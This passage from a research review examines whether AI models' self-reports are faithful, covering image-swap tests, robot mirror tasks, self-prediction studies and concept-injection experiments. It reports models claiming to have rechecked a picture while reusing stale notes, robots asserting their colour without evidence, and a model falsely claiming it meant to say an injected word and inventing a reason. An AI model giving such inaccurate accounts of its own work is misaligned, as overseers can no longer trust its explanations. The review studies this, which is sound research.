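A critic could say that the conflict VisualSwap creates is artificial, and that the model shouldn't be blamed for resolving it the wrong way. Pictures don't normally change while someone is describing them, so a model's notes about a picture usually stay true, and it makes sense for the model to rely on them. People also missed most of the swapped photographs in the choice-blindness experiments.

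Shi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that four models made remarks about checking in 87–97% of their answers, although the Instruct models needed a prompt to encourage reflection. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking was about as accurate when they swapped the picture at a remark it had written itself (35.3%) as when they added the standard sentence. Ten different wordings also produced similar results. So the added sentence doesn't explain the results, but these checks don't address how unnatural the swap itself is.

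The user's instruction is a better control. The swap is just as unnatural there and the old reasoning is still in the conversation, yet the largest Thinking model mostly recovers. The researchers also replaced the picture with a completely unrelated one, a change that takes no careful comparison to notice. The same model noticed it in 98.3% of cases after a user's instruction but only 35.6% after its own remark.

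However, the model may treat a user's instruction to look again as evidence that its answer is wrong, since people tend to ask for a second check when they suspect a mistake. To separate this effect from that of looking again, an experimenter should give the same instruction without changing the picture and count how many correct answers the model abandons. This control matters because the models in Zhu and colleagues' study often gave up correct answers when someone falsely said they were wrong.

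Once the software has reprocessed the conversation, nothing remains of the old picture except what the model wrote about it, so it is also slightly misleading to say that the models fail to notice a change. The model has to notice that its text doesn't match the current picture. VisualSwap shows that the model's remark often doesn't lead it to do this, but we can't use the results to estimate how often self-checks go wrong when the picture stays the same.

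The main test also excludes closed commercial models because it requires adding words to an unfinished answer, which their providers' interfaces don't allow. The team could test only the user's instruction on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% when it saw the new picture from the start. This result doesn't show whether the model looks again when it announces that it will.

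There was no real human control either. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs of pictures and found every important difference. But they had both pictures and knew there was a difference to find, unlike someone who has just written half a page about an angle of 60° and glances back at a diagram that now shows 50°.

### Old notes in newer models

A later test found that vision-language models differ widely in how often they update their answers when the picture changes. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 800 pairs with 16 models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. For each model, the test included only the pairs for which it could answer the question correctly with either picture. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B gave the new picture's answer in 88.0% of cases despite its old reasoning, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in only 22.6%.

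Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the old picture's answer in 7.0% of cases. Most of its other answers matched neither picture, so a low score after a swap doesn't always mean a model kept its old conclusion.

The team then deleted different parts of the old reasoning to find out which part kept the models from updating their answers. Deleting the observations and deductions about the old picture raised the share of updated answers by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the old final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. Models seem to reuse their notes, such as "the angle is 60°", rather than repeat a conclusion. A robot that had written "the blue cup is the one under the shelf" might therefore rely largely on that line when it "checks" the scene.

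Fan and colleagues also blocked the new computation from drawing on the old reasoning at all. Across five Qwen models, this cut the share of old answers from 39% to 4%, but the share of correct new answers rose only from 35% to 54%, so the models often still failed without the old reasoning. Using only a prompt gave no reliable improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of a user's instruction in VisualSwap. The two studies set up their prompts differently, which may contribute to the discrepancy.

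Their most worrying result concerns models that did correct themselves. The researchers took cases in which a model had given the right answer for the new picture, deleted the supporting evidence from that answer and let the model continue with the picture still available. The model then gave the old picture's answer in 69% of these cases, compared with 7% when it had never had the old reasoning. A correct answer after a second look therefore doesn't show that the old reasoning has stopped influencing the model.

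More training might make models better at checking their answers. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly train models to reflect by writing more text. It trains them to use visual feedback instead. A model that improved in this way might still describe its checking inaccurately.

### A robot in front of a mirror

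*Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily described in detail images they had not been given, and did strikingly well on visual benchmarks without the images. Their scores fell markedly when they were explicitly told to guess. It is therefore worth comparing a model's answers with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does to identify answers that only appear to rely on one.

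Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, applied this idea to statements that models make about themselves. They had eight models control a humanoid robot in a simulated room. The robot couldn't see its body directly, but it could find an unlabelled mirror, work out its own colour from the reflection and walk to the cube of the same colour. With three cubes to choose from, a random guess would be right a third of the time.

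Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90% of runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71%. Ministral 3 14B chose it in only 10%, although it detected the mirror in most runs. The percentages are consistent with 21 runs per model in each condition, so small differences between models mean little.

The researchers then removed the mirror and left the rest of the task unchanged, so the robot could no longer see its own colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still claimed to know its colour at some point in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% of runs, and GPT-5.1 in 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 52% of runs, possibly by luck or because of a clue in the scene that the researchers had missed.

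The prompt probably encouraged such claims. It told the models to use mirror evidence, even when there was no mirror, and required them to fill in an identity field at every step, although they could write "unknown". In another condition, set in a cluttered room with a partly hidden reflection, the prompt told the models only to explore and watch other robots. Almost none of them claimed a colour before seeing a reflection, and many runs ended without a definite claim. That condition differed in several other ways, so the prompt may not be the cause. But a robot asked "why did you do that?" is also under pressure to give an answer, so experimenters should make it easy to reply "I don't know".

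A false statement could also override what the mirror showed. When the prompt began by misstating the robot's colour, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 90% to 14%, although it saw the mirror in every run. GPT-5.1 scored 52% with or without the false statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at least once in 95% of runs but chose the matching cube in only 33%. A robot's actions can evidently contradict its self-reports even when it has the information it needs.

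Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-referential language alone is not evidence of grounded self-identification, meaning identification that depends on what the robot has seen of itself. Their experiments support this well. They didn't test people, so they can't say how often a person in the same situation would guess or trust a false description. Even the successful robots were not introspecting, since anyone else in the room could have seen their colour.

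### Which claims can behaviour refute?

Suppose the constructed robot says that it calls a cup blue only if most of the surface looks blue. An experimenter can test this by showing it cups that are partly blue and partly green. If the robot correctly estimates that a cup is 20% blue and still calls it blue, it hasn't followed its stated rule. The experimenter can conclude this without knowing anything about the robot's activations.

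A robot's claim to have looked again can also be tested by changing what it sees. If someone replaces the blue cup with a green one and the robot then says "I've checked again, and that is the blue cup", its answer didn't depend on the new picture in the way its words implied. The robot may still have attended to the picture. In VisualSwap, the models' attention to the image rose somewhat after their own remarks, but this evidently didn't correct most of their answers.

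Passing either test is harder to interpret. A robot might follow its 50% rule because training gave it a habit of saying "half" and a separate habit of changing its answer at about half. The rule would then predict the robot's answers without having produced them. A robot that reliably spots swapped cups might do so by solving the task again each time. That would make the robot safer, but it wouldn't show that it knew anything about its first attempt.

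A behavioural test could also show that the robot's claim about the shadow is false. An experimenter could remove the shadow from the original image and rerun the request with everything else unchanged. If the robot still pointed at the green cup, the error didn't depend on the shadow. If it pointed at the blue cup instead, the shadow probably contributed to the error and the robot's explanation was right about that, although a visitor could have guessed the same thing.

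## Whether a model describes itself better than an observer can

Rerunning the request without the shadow can show whether the robot was right about its own mistake. Someone also has to ask a visitor to find out whether the robot knew anything the visitor didn't. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made this kind of comparison with people, between readers of a job applicant's file and observers who had never seen one. Several groups have since made it with language models.

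An experimenter gives an observer model the same outward evidence as the first model, asks both of them the same questions about the first model, and subtracts one score from the other:

$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{self}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{observer}}$$

If $G$ is zero, the self-reports show no privileged access, however accurate they are. $G$ can also be negative. In Kim and Moon's study, for example, the open vision-language models predicted their own weak spots much less accurately than the average record of the other models did.

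A robot can produce a positive $G$ without introspection. Suppose Robot D and Robot E look at the same 100 photographs of cups in bad light and would point at the same cup in 70 of them. An experimenter asks both robots which cup Robot D would choose in each photograph, and each answers with the cup that looks blue to it. Robot D gets all 100 right and Robot E gets 70, so $G$ is 30 points, even though Robot D used only what it saw in the photographs.

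Testing the robots in both directions doesn't help, because Robot E would have the same advantage in predicting itself. The most informative observer is a model that closely resembles the target but isn't an exact copy. An exact copy of Robot D, given the same conversation, would recompute the same activations and give the same answers, so Robot D could never predict itself better than the copy could.

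### Predicting the second letter

Most later studies respond to an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about answers they hadn't given yet. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If told to suppose it had been given that text and asked for the second character of its answer, it should reply "u". The researchers asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the word "suppose" and just complete the sentence. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

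Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of questions about that model's behaviour. The test used new kinds of prompt, such as continuing a list of animals, but covered the same properties as the training.

| Target model and question | Target about itself | Observer model | $G$, in points |
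|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B: properties of its short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o: properties of its short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | +12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: whether pressure such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | −2.0 |

More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

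Llama also learned to estimate how likely its alternative answers were, although its training examples gave only its most likely answer to each prompt. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the observer model's error was still 21.3.

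In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had already trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behaviour. This fine-tuning included no questions about its new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. So its predictions weren't just based on what it had learned about itself in the earlier training.

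The ability was limited. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their response, the name they would give a story's main character or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Training in self-prediction also didn't clearly improve related skills, such as coordinating with a copy of themselves. The last row of the table is the most relevant to the constructed robot, which explains itself only after a person complains. It shows that the observer model predicted whether Llama would give in to a challenge at least as well as Llama itself did.

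### Comparing a model with its twin

Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behaved differently, which makes their main result vulnerable to the problem with Robots D and E. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to correct for this. They used 21 open models from four families, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training and so were about as similar as language models get.

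The test needs an internal fact that the experimenter can measure directly, and the probabilities a model assigns to sentences provide one. Its preference between two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The two sentences might differ by a single word that makes one of them ungrammatical. The researchers also asked the model in words which sentence was better English, and calculated a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, they correlated $A$'s stated preferences with $B$'s direct ones. In simplified form, their analysis fits

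$$r_{AB} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{similarity}(A, B) + b_2\,[A = B]$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the two models are the same and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, $b_2$ should be positive. $A$'s words should predict $A$'s probabilities better than the similarity between $A$ and itself already implies.

They found no such effect. Models predicted each other better the more similar they were, but a model predicted itself no better than this similarity would suggest, and if anything slightly worse. The result was the same when the models chose the next word of a text, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Those have no correct continuation, so models are less likely to agree and any self-knowledge should be easier to detect.

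This is good evidence against reading a model's judgment of a sentence as a report of its own probabilities, but weaker evidence about introspection in general. The prompts asked about English, and a model can answer that "the keys is here" is bad English without using information about itself. The correlations were also small throughout, never above 0.25 in the grammar experiment, which limits how large a difference between a model and its twin could be. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, and none of the models they tested had been trained in self-prediction.

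### High or low temperature?

The dispute over temperature reports shows that a simple change in wording can expose a bad self-report. When Comșa and Shanahan directly asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, its usual reply was that it had none. When the prompt stated that it had one, it correctly estimated a low setting, and the reason it gave was that its recent replies had been consistent and focused. At a high setting, its reply was in slightly garbled English and again stated that it had no such parameter. Its estimates were better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants and then estimated the temperature from that sentence.

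Song and colleagues repeated the elephant test on four newer models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They also varied the request, asking for a sentence, a factual sentence or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

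They then took only sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures and compared the judgments of the model that had just written each sentence with those of a different model that saw the sentence and the request. Both models were about as accurate as random guessing.

So for these models $G$ is roughly zero because neither the models nor their observers could do the task. That undermines the original example, but it is weak evidence about other internal states. As Comșa and Shanahan say, a model has no direct access to its temperature. The software applies this setting outside the network, in the last step, when it turns the network's scores into a choice of words. The constructed robot's error in recognising a colour, by contrast, would be somewhere in the activations.

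The experiment suggests an easy way to check the robot's explanation. An engineer could ask about the same error in two separate conversations, with "Did the light confuse you?" in one and "Did you mishear me?" in the other. If the explanation changes with the question, at least one of the answers wasn't based on what actually caused the error.

### Washing machines for Gregor Samsa

A model is less likely to be relying on general knowledge when it reports an arbitrary fact about itself. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes models that were fine-tuned to have random preferences and could then state numerically how much weight they gave each attribute of an option. Further training made these descriptions more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to decisions the models hadn't been fine-tuned on.

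Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeat and extend the experiment. They invented 100 characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine, and gave each one five random weights $p_i$ for attributes like noise and price. The value of an option $x$ to the character is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

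where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$ and the fraction rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The model saw many pairs of washing machines and learned to pick the one with the higher value. It never saw the weights. Later, in a separate conversation, the researchers asked it for the weights Samsa would use. They compared its statements with the weights that its actual choices implied.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to choose as intended long before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it stated correlated at only about 0.25 with those it was using. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to describe anything. Smaller Qwen3 models trained the same way also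 chose well but described their choices poorly. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between stated and actual weights was negative.

An accurate self-report could still be unconnected to the choices it describes, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for a common source inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but one was good at describing its preferences and the other was bad at it. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others (1 would mean identical patterns). In a model that reports accurately, the same stored information seems to drive both the choice and the description.

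Storing the information early in the network also appeared to help. A 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't describe its preferences after ordinary training became markedly better at it when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that the later layers, which put things into words, can use only what the earlier layers provide. Similarly, a robot's colour judgment might be good enough to steer its pointing but arise too late in the network for the robot to use it in an explanation.

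These results are impressive, but they may not concern self-knowledge. "Gregor Samsa cares about noise" is a fact about a character, and a model might learn it from thousands of choices much as it learns other facts about people. An outsider who watched the model choose could learn it too, since the researchers recovered the model's weights from its choices with a standard statistical method. The model has an advantage only over someone who has seen neither its training nor its choices.

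### Explaining features, hints and answers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model could interpret itself better than an outside analyst of its behaviour could. Old rule-based programs could print the rule they had just applied. A neural network has no such rule to print, but its activations may still contain information about its computation that the network itself could use.

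In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain its own internal workings better than another model can. They used existing interpretability tools to find what certain features of a network encode, how its activations affect one another and which words of the input influenced its output. They then fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of descriptions of these facts. After this training, a model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

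A network represents features in its own format, which another model has to learn from scratch. This gives the network an advantage in describing itself, which would be useful to engineers. Lindsey interprets Binder's results similarly. He thinks models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't take this to show that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

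More recent comparisons disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's other answers. It compares this explanation with one from a model of a different family that gave the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family tested, including Gemma 3, whose models write no hidden reasoning that could have given them an advantage. But two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and a model that explains itself by solving the problem again will probably give its own usual reasons. The comparison would be more informative if the outside explainer were a twin of the model.

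*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims closer to the robot's claim about the shadow, which implies that the robot would have pointed at the blue cup in better light. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave if something in a conversation were different. Both improved a lot, but neither judged claims about itself any better than the other model judged them after training on the same data. The paper also notes that earlier studies disagreed on whether models have privileged access when predicting the effect of a hint. Binder and colleagues found none, while Li and colleagues found some.

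On current evidence, an observer model is more likely to at least match the robot's accuracy on the claim about the shadow than on any other part of the robot's sentence. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people, too, may explain their own behavior no more accurately than an observer would.

### Neurofeedback without a brain

In one kind of human neurofeedback experiment, a person in a scanner sees a circle and has to make it bigger. The circle's size depends on a pattern in her brain activity, but nobody tells her which pattern. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences 1 or 0 according to where each sentence's activations fell along it. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a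 new one. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, success at this task seemed to show that it could monitor them.

But the model computes its activations from the sentences, and one of the directions separated morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" as opposed to "I hate you". A model could infer from the examples that kind sentences have the label 1 and continue the pattern, and so could anyone who read the same examples.

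Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction, so that it was still a real feature of the activations but no longer corresponded to anything in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Second, for other directions, computed without moral labels, they trained a simple classifier that used only the numbers representing individual words before the network processes them in context. This classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions. In terms of $G$, the classifier is a very simple observer, and the model has no advantage over it.

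Their re-analysis of a similar experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of result. In that experiment, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris is given a text stating that it is Rome, and has to report how strongly each of the two beliefs is present in its activations. Gemma-3-27B chose the right one of three categories for the strength of the true belief in 48% of cases. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict, did so in 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

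Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also altered the model's activations, found that its reports shifted accordingly, and took this as evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model works out its answer from the two names, altering its representation of a name would shift the answer even without monitoring.

These experiments can't show privileged access, but they also don't prove that the models ignored their activations. A model might do as well as a classifier but get its answers in a different way. The shuffled labels are also a hard test, because a network like this has thousands of dimensions, and finding one arbitrary direction from a limited number of examples would be difficult even for a program that could read the activations directly.

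### Saying the same sentence fifty times

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. After seeing the labelled examples, a model had to write a sentence like those labelled 1, and its activations moved in the right direction. Aoki and colleagues point out that the model could do this simply by writing something kind. In another version, the experimenters replaced the model's sentence with a fixed one, but the model might still have planned to write something kind, which could have affected its activations.

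Their own design removes the clue. On every turn, the model must repeat one fixed sentence and then receives a score from 0 to 100. Its only instruction is to maximise the score. A classifier calculates the score from the model's activations, for example from how positive the sentence seems to be in the model's internal state, but neither the model nor anyone reading the conversation knows this. In some sessions the researchers reversed the scoring, and in others they made the scores random. They tested four open models on sentences from three datasets, with 50 turns per session.

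If the models could control the relevant state, it should have moved up under normal scoring and down under reversed scoring. On a set of neutral film-review sentences, it drifted up under normal, reversed and random scoring. The team compared the final turns and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, which included the models' own judgments of the sentence. The effects were small and appeared mostly in one dataset and one model.

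Forty-five is too many to attribute to chance, so the scores had some effect. They may have worked as praise. If a sentence already registers as slightly positive, normal scoring gives the model high numbers and reversed scoring gives it low ones. Fifty turns of high scores could make a conversation more cheerful without the model learning anything about its activations. More than half of the significant results came from the dataset about positive and negative sentiment, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is speculation, and the experiment doesn't test it.

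The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models. Ji-An and colleagues note that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for the brain's connections to change, whereas a model in these experiments has to learn within one conversation with its weights fixed. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing their test doesn't rule out the ability.

A model might raise its score by learning which sentences score well, by using access to its own activations to choose sentences, or by changing how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. A follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), separates these possibilities by secretly having a different model write the sentences, so the target model can't be choosing them. As its title indicates, the study found some control over activations, but not much.

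### Simulation and stored self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models achieved the positive results by simulating themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would compute the answer, "Fuji", in its earlier layers and then pick out the "u" in later ones, without writing the word down. This would explain why the models did badly on stories and reviews, which are too long to compute in one step. It would also explain why GPT-4o could predict its changed behaviour, since a simulation run on the new weights would give the new answers.

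Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would meet their condition of privileged access, but would not meet their condition that the model represents its own states. In simulation, the model computes what it would say and uses the result like any other intermediate step. Robot D did much the same when it predicted its own choice by looking at the cups.

Simulation is a less natural explanation for the washing machines. A model could imagine many purchases and estimate the weights from them, but it would have to do so without writing anything down. It seems more likely that training left it with a stored fact about what Samsa wants, which both its choices and its statements draw on. According to Singh and colleagues, the original paper on these experiments also allows that the models may be reporting stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring a decision as they make it. A person who says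 "I always overcook pasta" usually relies on the same kind of knowledge and doesn't need to look at the pan.

Self-simulation or stored self-knowledge could make the constructed robot's explanations more accurate than an observer model's. A robot that simulates itself would look at the photograph again, mistake the green cup for blue again, and correctly conclude that this mistake caused the error. An observer model with better colour vision might never guess that. A robot with stored self-knowledge might have learned from training that it confuses green and blue in poor light. That would be useful to a repair engineer, who might not care where the knowledge came from.

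But neither robot would be reporting what happened on this occasion. Suppose the network had classified both cups correctly, but a brief disturbance in its activations had made it give the wrong cup's coordinates. The simulating robot would look again, find the blue cup easily and be unable to explain why it had missed. The robot with stored self-knowledge would cite the shadow as usual. To test whether a model can report what happened on a particular occasion, an experimenter has to change its activations directly while keeping the picture, the conversation and the weights the same.

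## Experiments that change a model's internal state and ask for a report

To test whether a robot can report a brief disturbance in its network, an engineer can cause one herself and check the robot's report against what she did and when. In an ordinary conversation, the person asking for an explanation has no record of what happened in the network to check it against.

Concept injection, the technique Lindsey used with language models, provides the missing record of the model's internal state. The experimenter chooses which concept to inject, so they know what a truthful report should mention, and nothing in the text reveals the concept.

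### How to inject a concept

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Record its activations for many other words in the same way, average them, and subtract the average from the recording for bread. This leaves a pattern for bread in particular.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
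4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the bread pattern to its activations while it processes the question and writes its answer.
5. Compare these answers with the answers on untouched trials.

In symbols,

$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} a_w, \qquad h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the recording for concept $c$, the sum runs over $N$ other words, $h_{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

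The experimenter has to search for a layer and a strength that work. Models usually fail to report weak injections, while very strong ones disrupt the answer. A strong injection of "dust" led one model to describe a faint speck of dust as though it could see one.

Lindsey considers it more interesting for a model to notice an injection (detection) than to name the injected concept (identification). An injected "bread" pattern could by itself make the model say "bread", as in his example of a model stimulated to say "love".

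### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, which for Opus 4.1 was a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. A successful response had to be coherent, report an injection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters, which it could have inferred from its own text.

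None of the ordinary Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so guessing can't explain the successes, especially since the model also had to name the right word. But Opus 4.1 failed in about four out of five trials with an injection. After an injection of "ocean", it answered that it didn't detect an injected thought but added that the ocean was calm, so the concept had affected its wording without changing its answer about whether it detected an injection.

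Detection also depended on the kind of pattern injected. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model reported any of them, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. When Lindsey injected the reverse of a concept's pattern, the model detected the reversed pattern about as often as the original, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible rule.

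Even a successful report can contain details that nobody can verify. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with shouting, but also described it as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey accepts that the detection and identification were grounded in the model's state, but suspects that the rest was embellishment.

The prompt had already told the model that someone might be injecting thoughts. When Lindsey left this out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers gave any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept. A person who asks a robot why it pointed at the wrong cup would not normally give it such a hint either.

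In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models he tested could do both well above chance, so the injected concept hadn't simply replaced what they read. He also told models either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while copying a sentence. The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when they were told to think about them. He acknowledges that models may not need to be aware of a state to control it in this way.

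### "Did you mean to say that?"

In the experiment closest to the robot's situation, a model answers a question about something it appears to have just done. The model reads a sentence, and the user asks which word comes to mind. The experimenter writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the transcript as the model's reply. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

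Lindsey then injected the pattern for bread into the activations over the original sentence, before the reply. The transcript stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Sometimes it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting a matching concept had more effect than injecting an unrelated one. Injecting the matching concept after the reply, over the user's follow-up question, did not have a similar effect.

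If the model had only reread the transcript, it would have answered the same way in every condition, so its answer must have depended on what its activations contained before the word appeared. The constructed robot also acts in one turn and explains itself in the next, so its explanation would need the same kind of dependence.

Lindsey thinks the model checked the word against an earlier intention, meaning its own prediction of what it would say. However, the model had never chosen a word, so it had no real choice to remember. The injection may also have made the sentence seem partly about bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable response. He tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it, but a model might copy a sentence perfectly and still associate it with bread.

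The experiment also shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. The model's claim that it had meant to say "bread" was false, even though a feature of its activations had produced the claim. A robot with a corrupted internal state could similarly report that it had meant to point at the green cup.

This effect was strongest in a layer slightly over halfway through the network and absent at the layer that worked best for injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models use separate mechanisms for different introspective tasks. If so, a robot that can detect one kind of internal error may miss another.

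### Why models guess "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injected-thoughts experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. These figures include only coherent answers and can't be directly compared with Claude's 20%, which counts only trials in which the model also named the right concept. Neither open model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

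The open models were much worse at identifying the concept. Qwen named the right one in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald infer from this that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong answers should often be related to it. For instance, a model injected with "volcanoes" might say "mountain". The researchers think that when the models did name the right concept, it was mostly because the injection made them more likely to produce that word.

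Three further experiments support their account:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word itself, such as "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved less, by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Neither model reported an injection on untouched trials, even with the odd word in the transcript.
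- They stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct ones took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and about 43 when it was at layer 35.

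The delay suggests that Qwen first determined that it had detected something, then defaulted to a stock word, and named the right concept only if the injection had enough time to change the answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people have a real signal that something has happened but invent an account of what it was.

Lindsey's 20% success rate for Opus 4.1 doesn't show that the model detected which concept he had injected. He counted a trial as a success only when the model named the right concept, but he injected the concept throughout the model's answer, so the injection could have directly produced many of the correct names.

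### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey considered two ways an injection might make a model say "yes" without detecting anything. The injection could push the model towards affirmative answers in general, or it could make the model less confident in whatever it would otherwise have said. Lower confidence would raise the entropy of the model's answers, meaning that the probability is spread more evenly over the possible replies. Since models nearly always answer "no" on trials without an injection, this would produce more false claims of detection.

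Suppose the model can only say "yes" or "no", and let $z$ be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(kz + b)}}$$

On an untouched trial, $k = 1$ and $b = 0$. A general push towards "yes" raises $b$, while a loss of confidence shrinks $k$ towards zero. If $z$ is −5, the model says "yes" less than 1% of the time. Either raising $b$ to 4 or reducing $k$ to 0.2 increases this to 27%. Either change could therefore produce a detection rate of 27% even if the model detected nothing.

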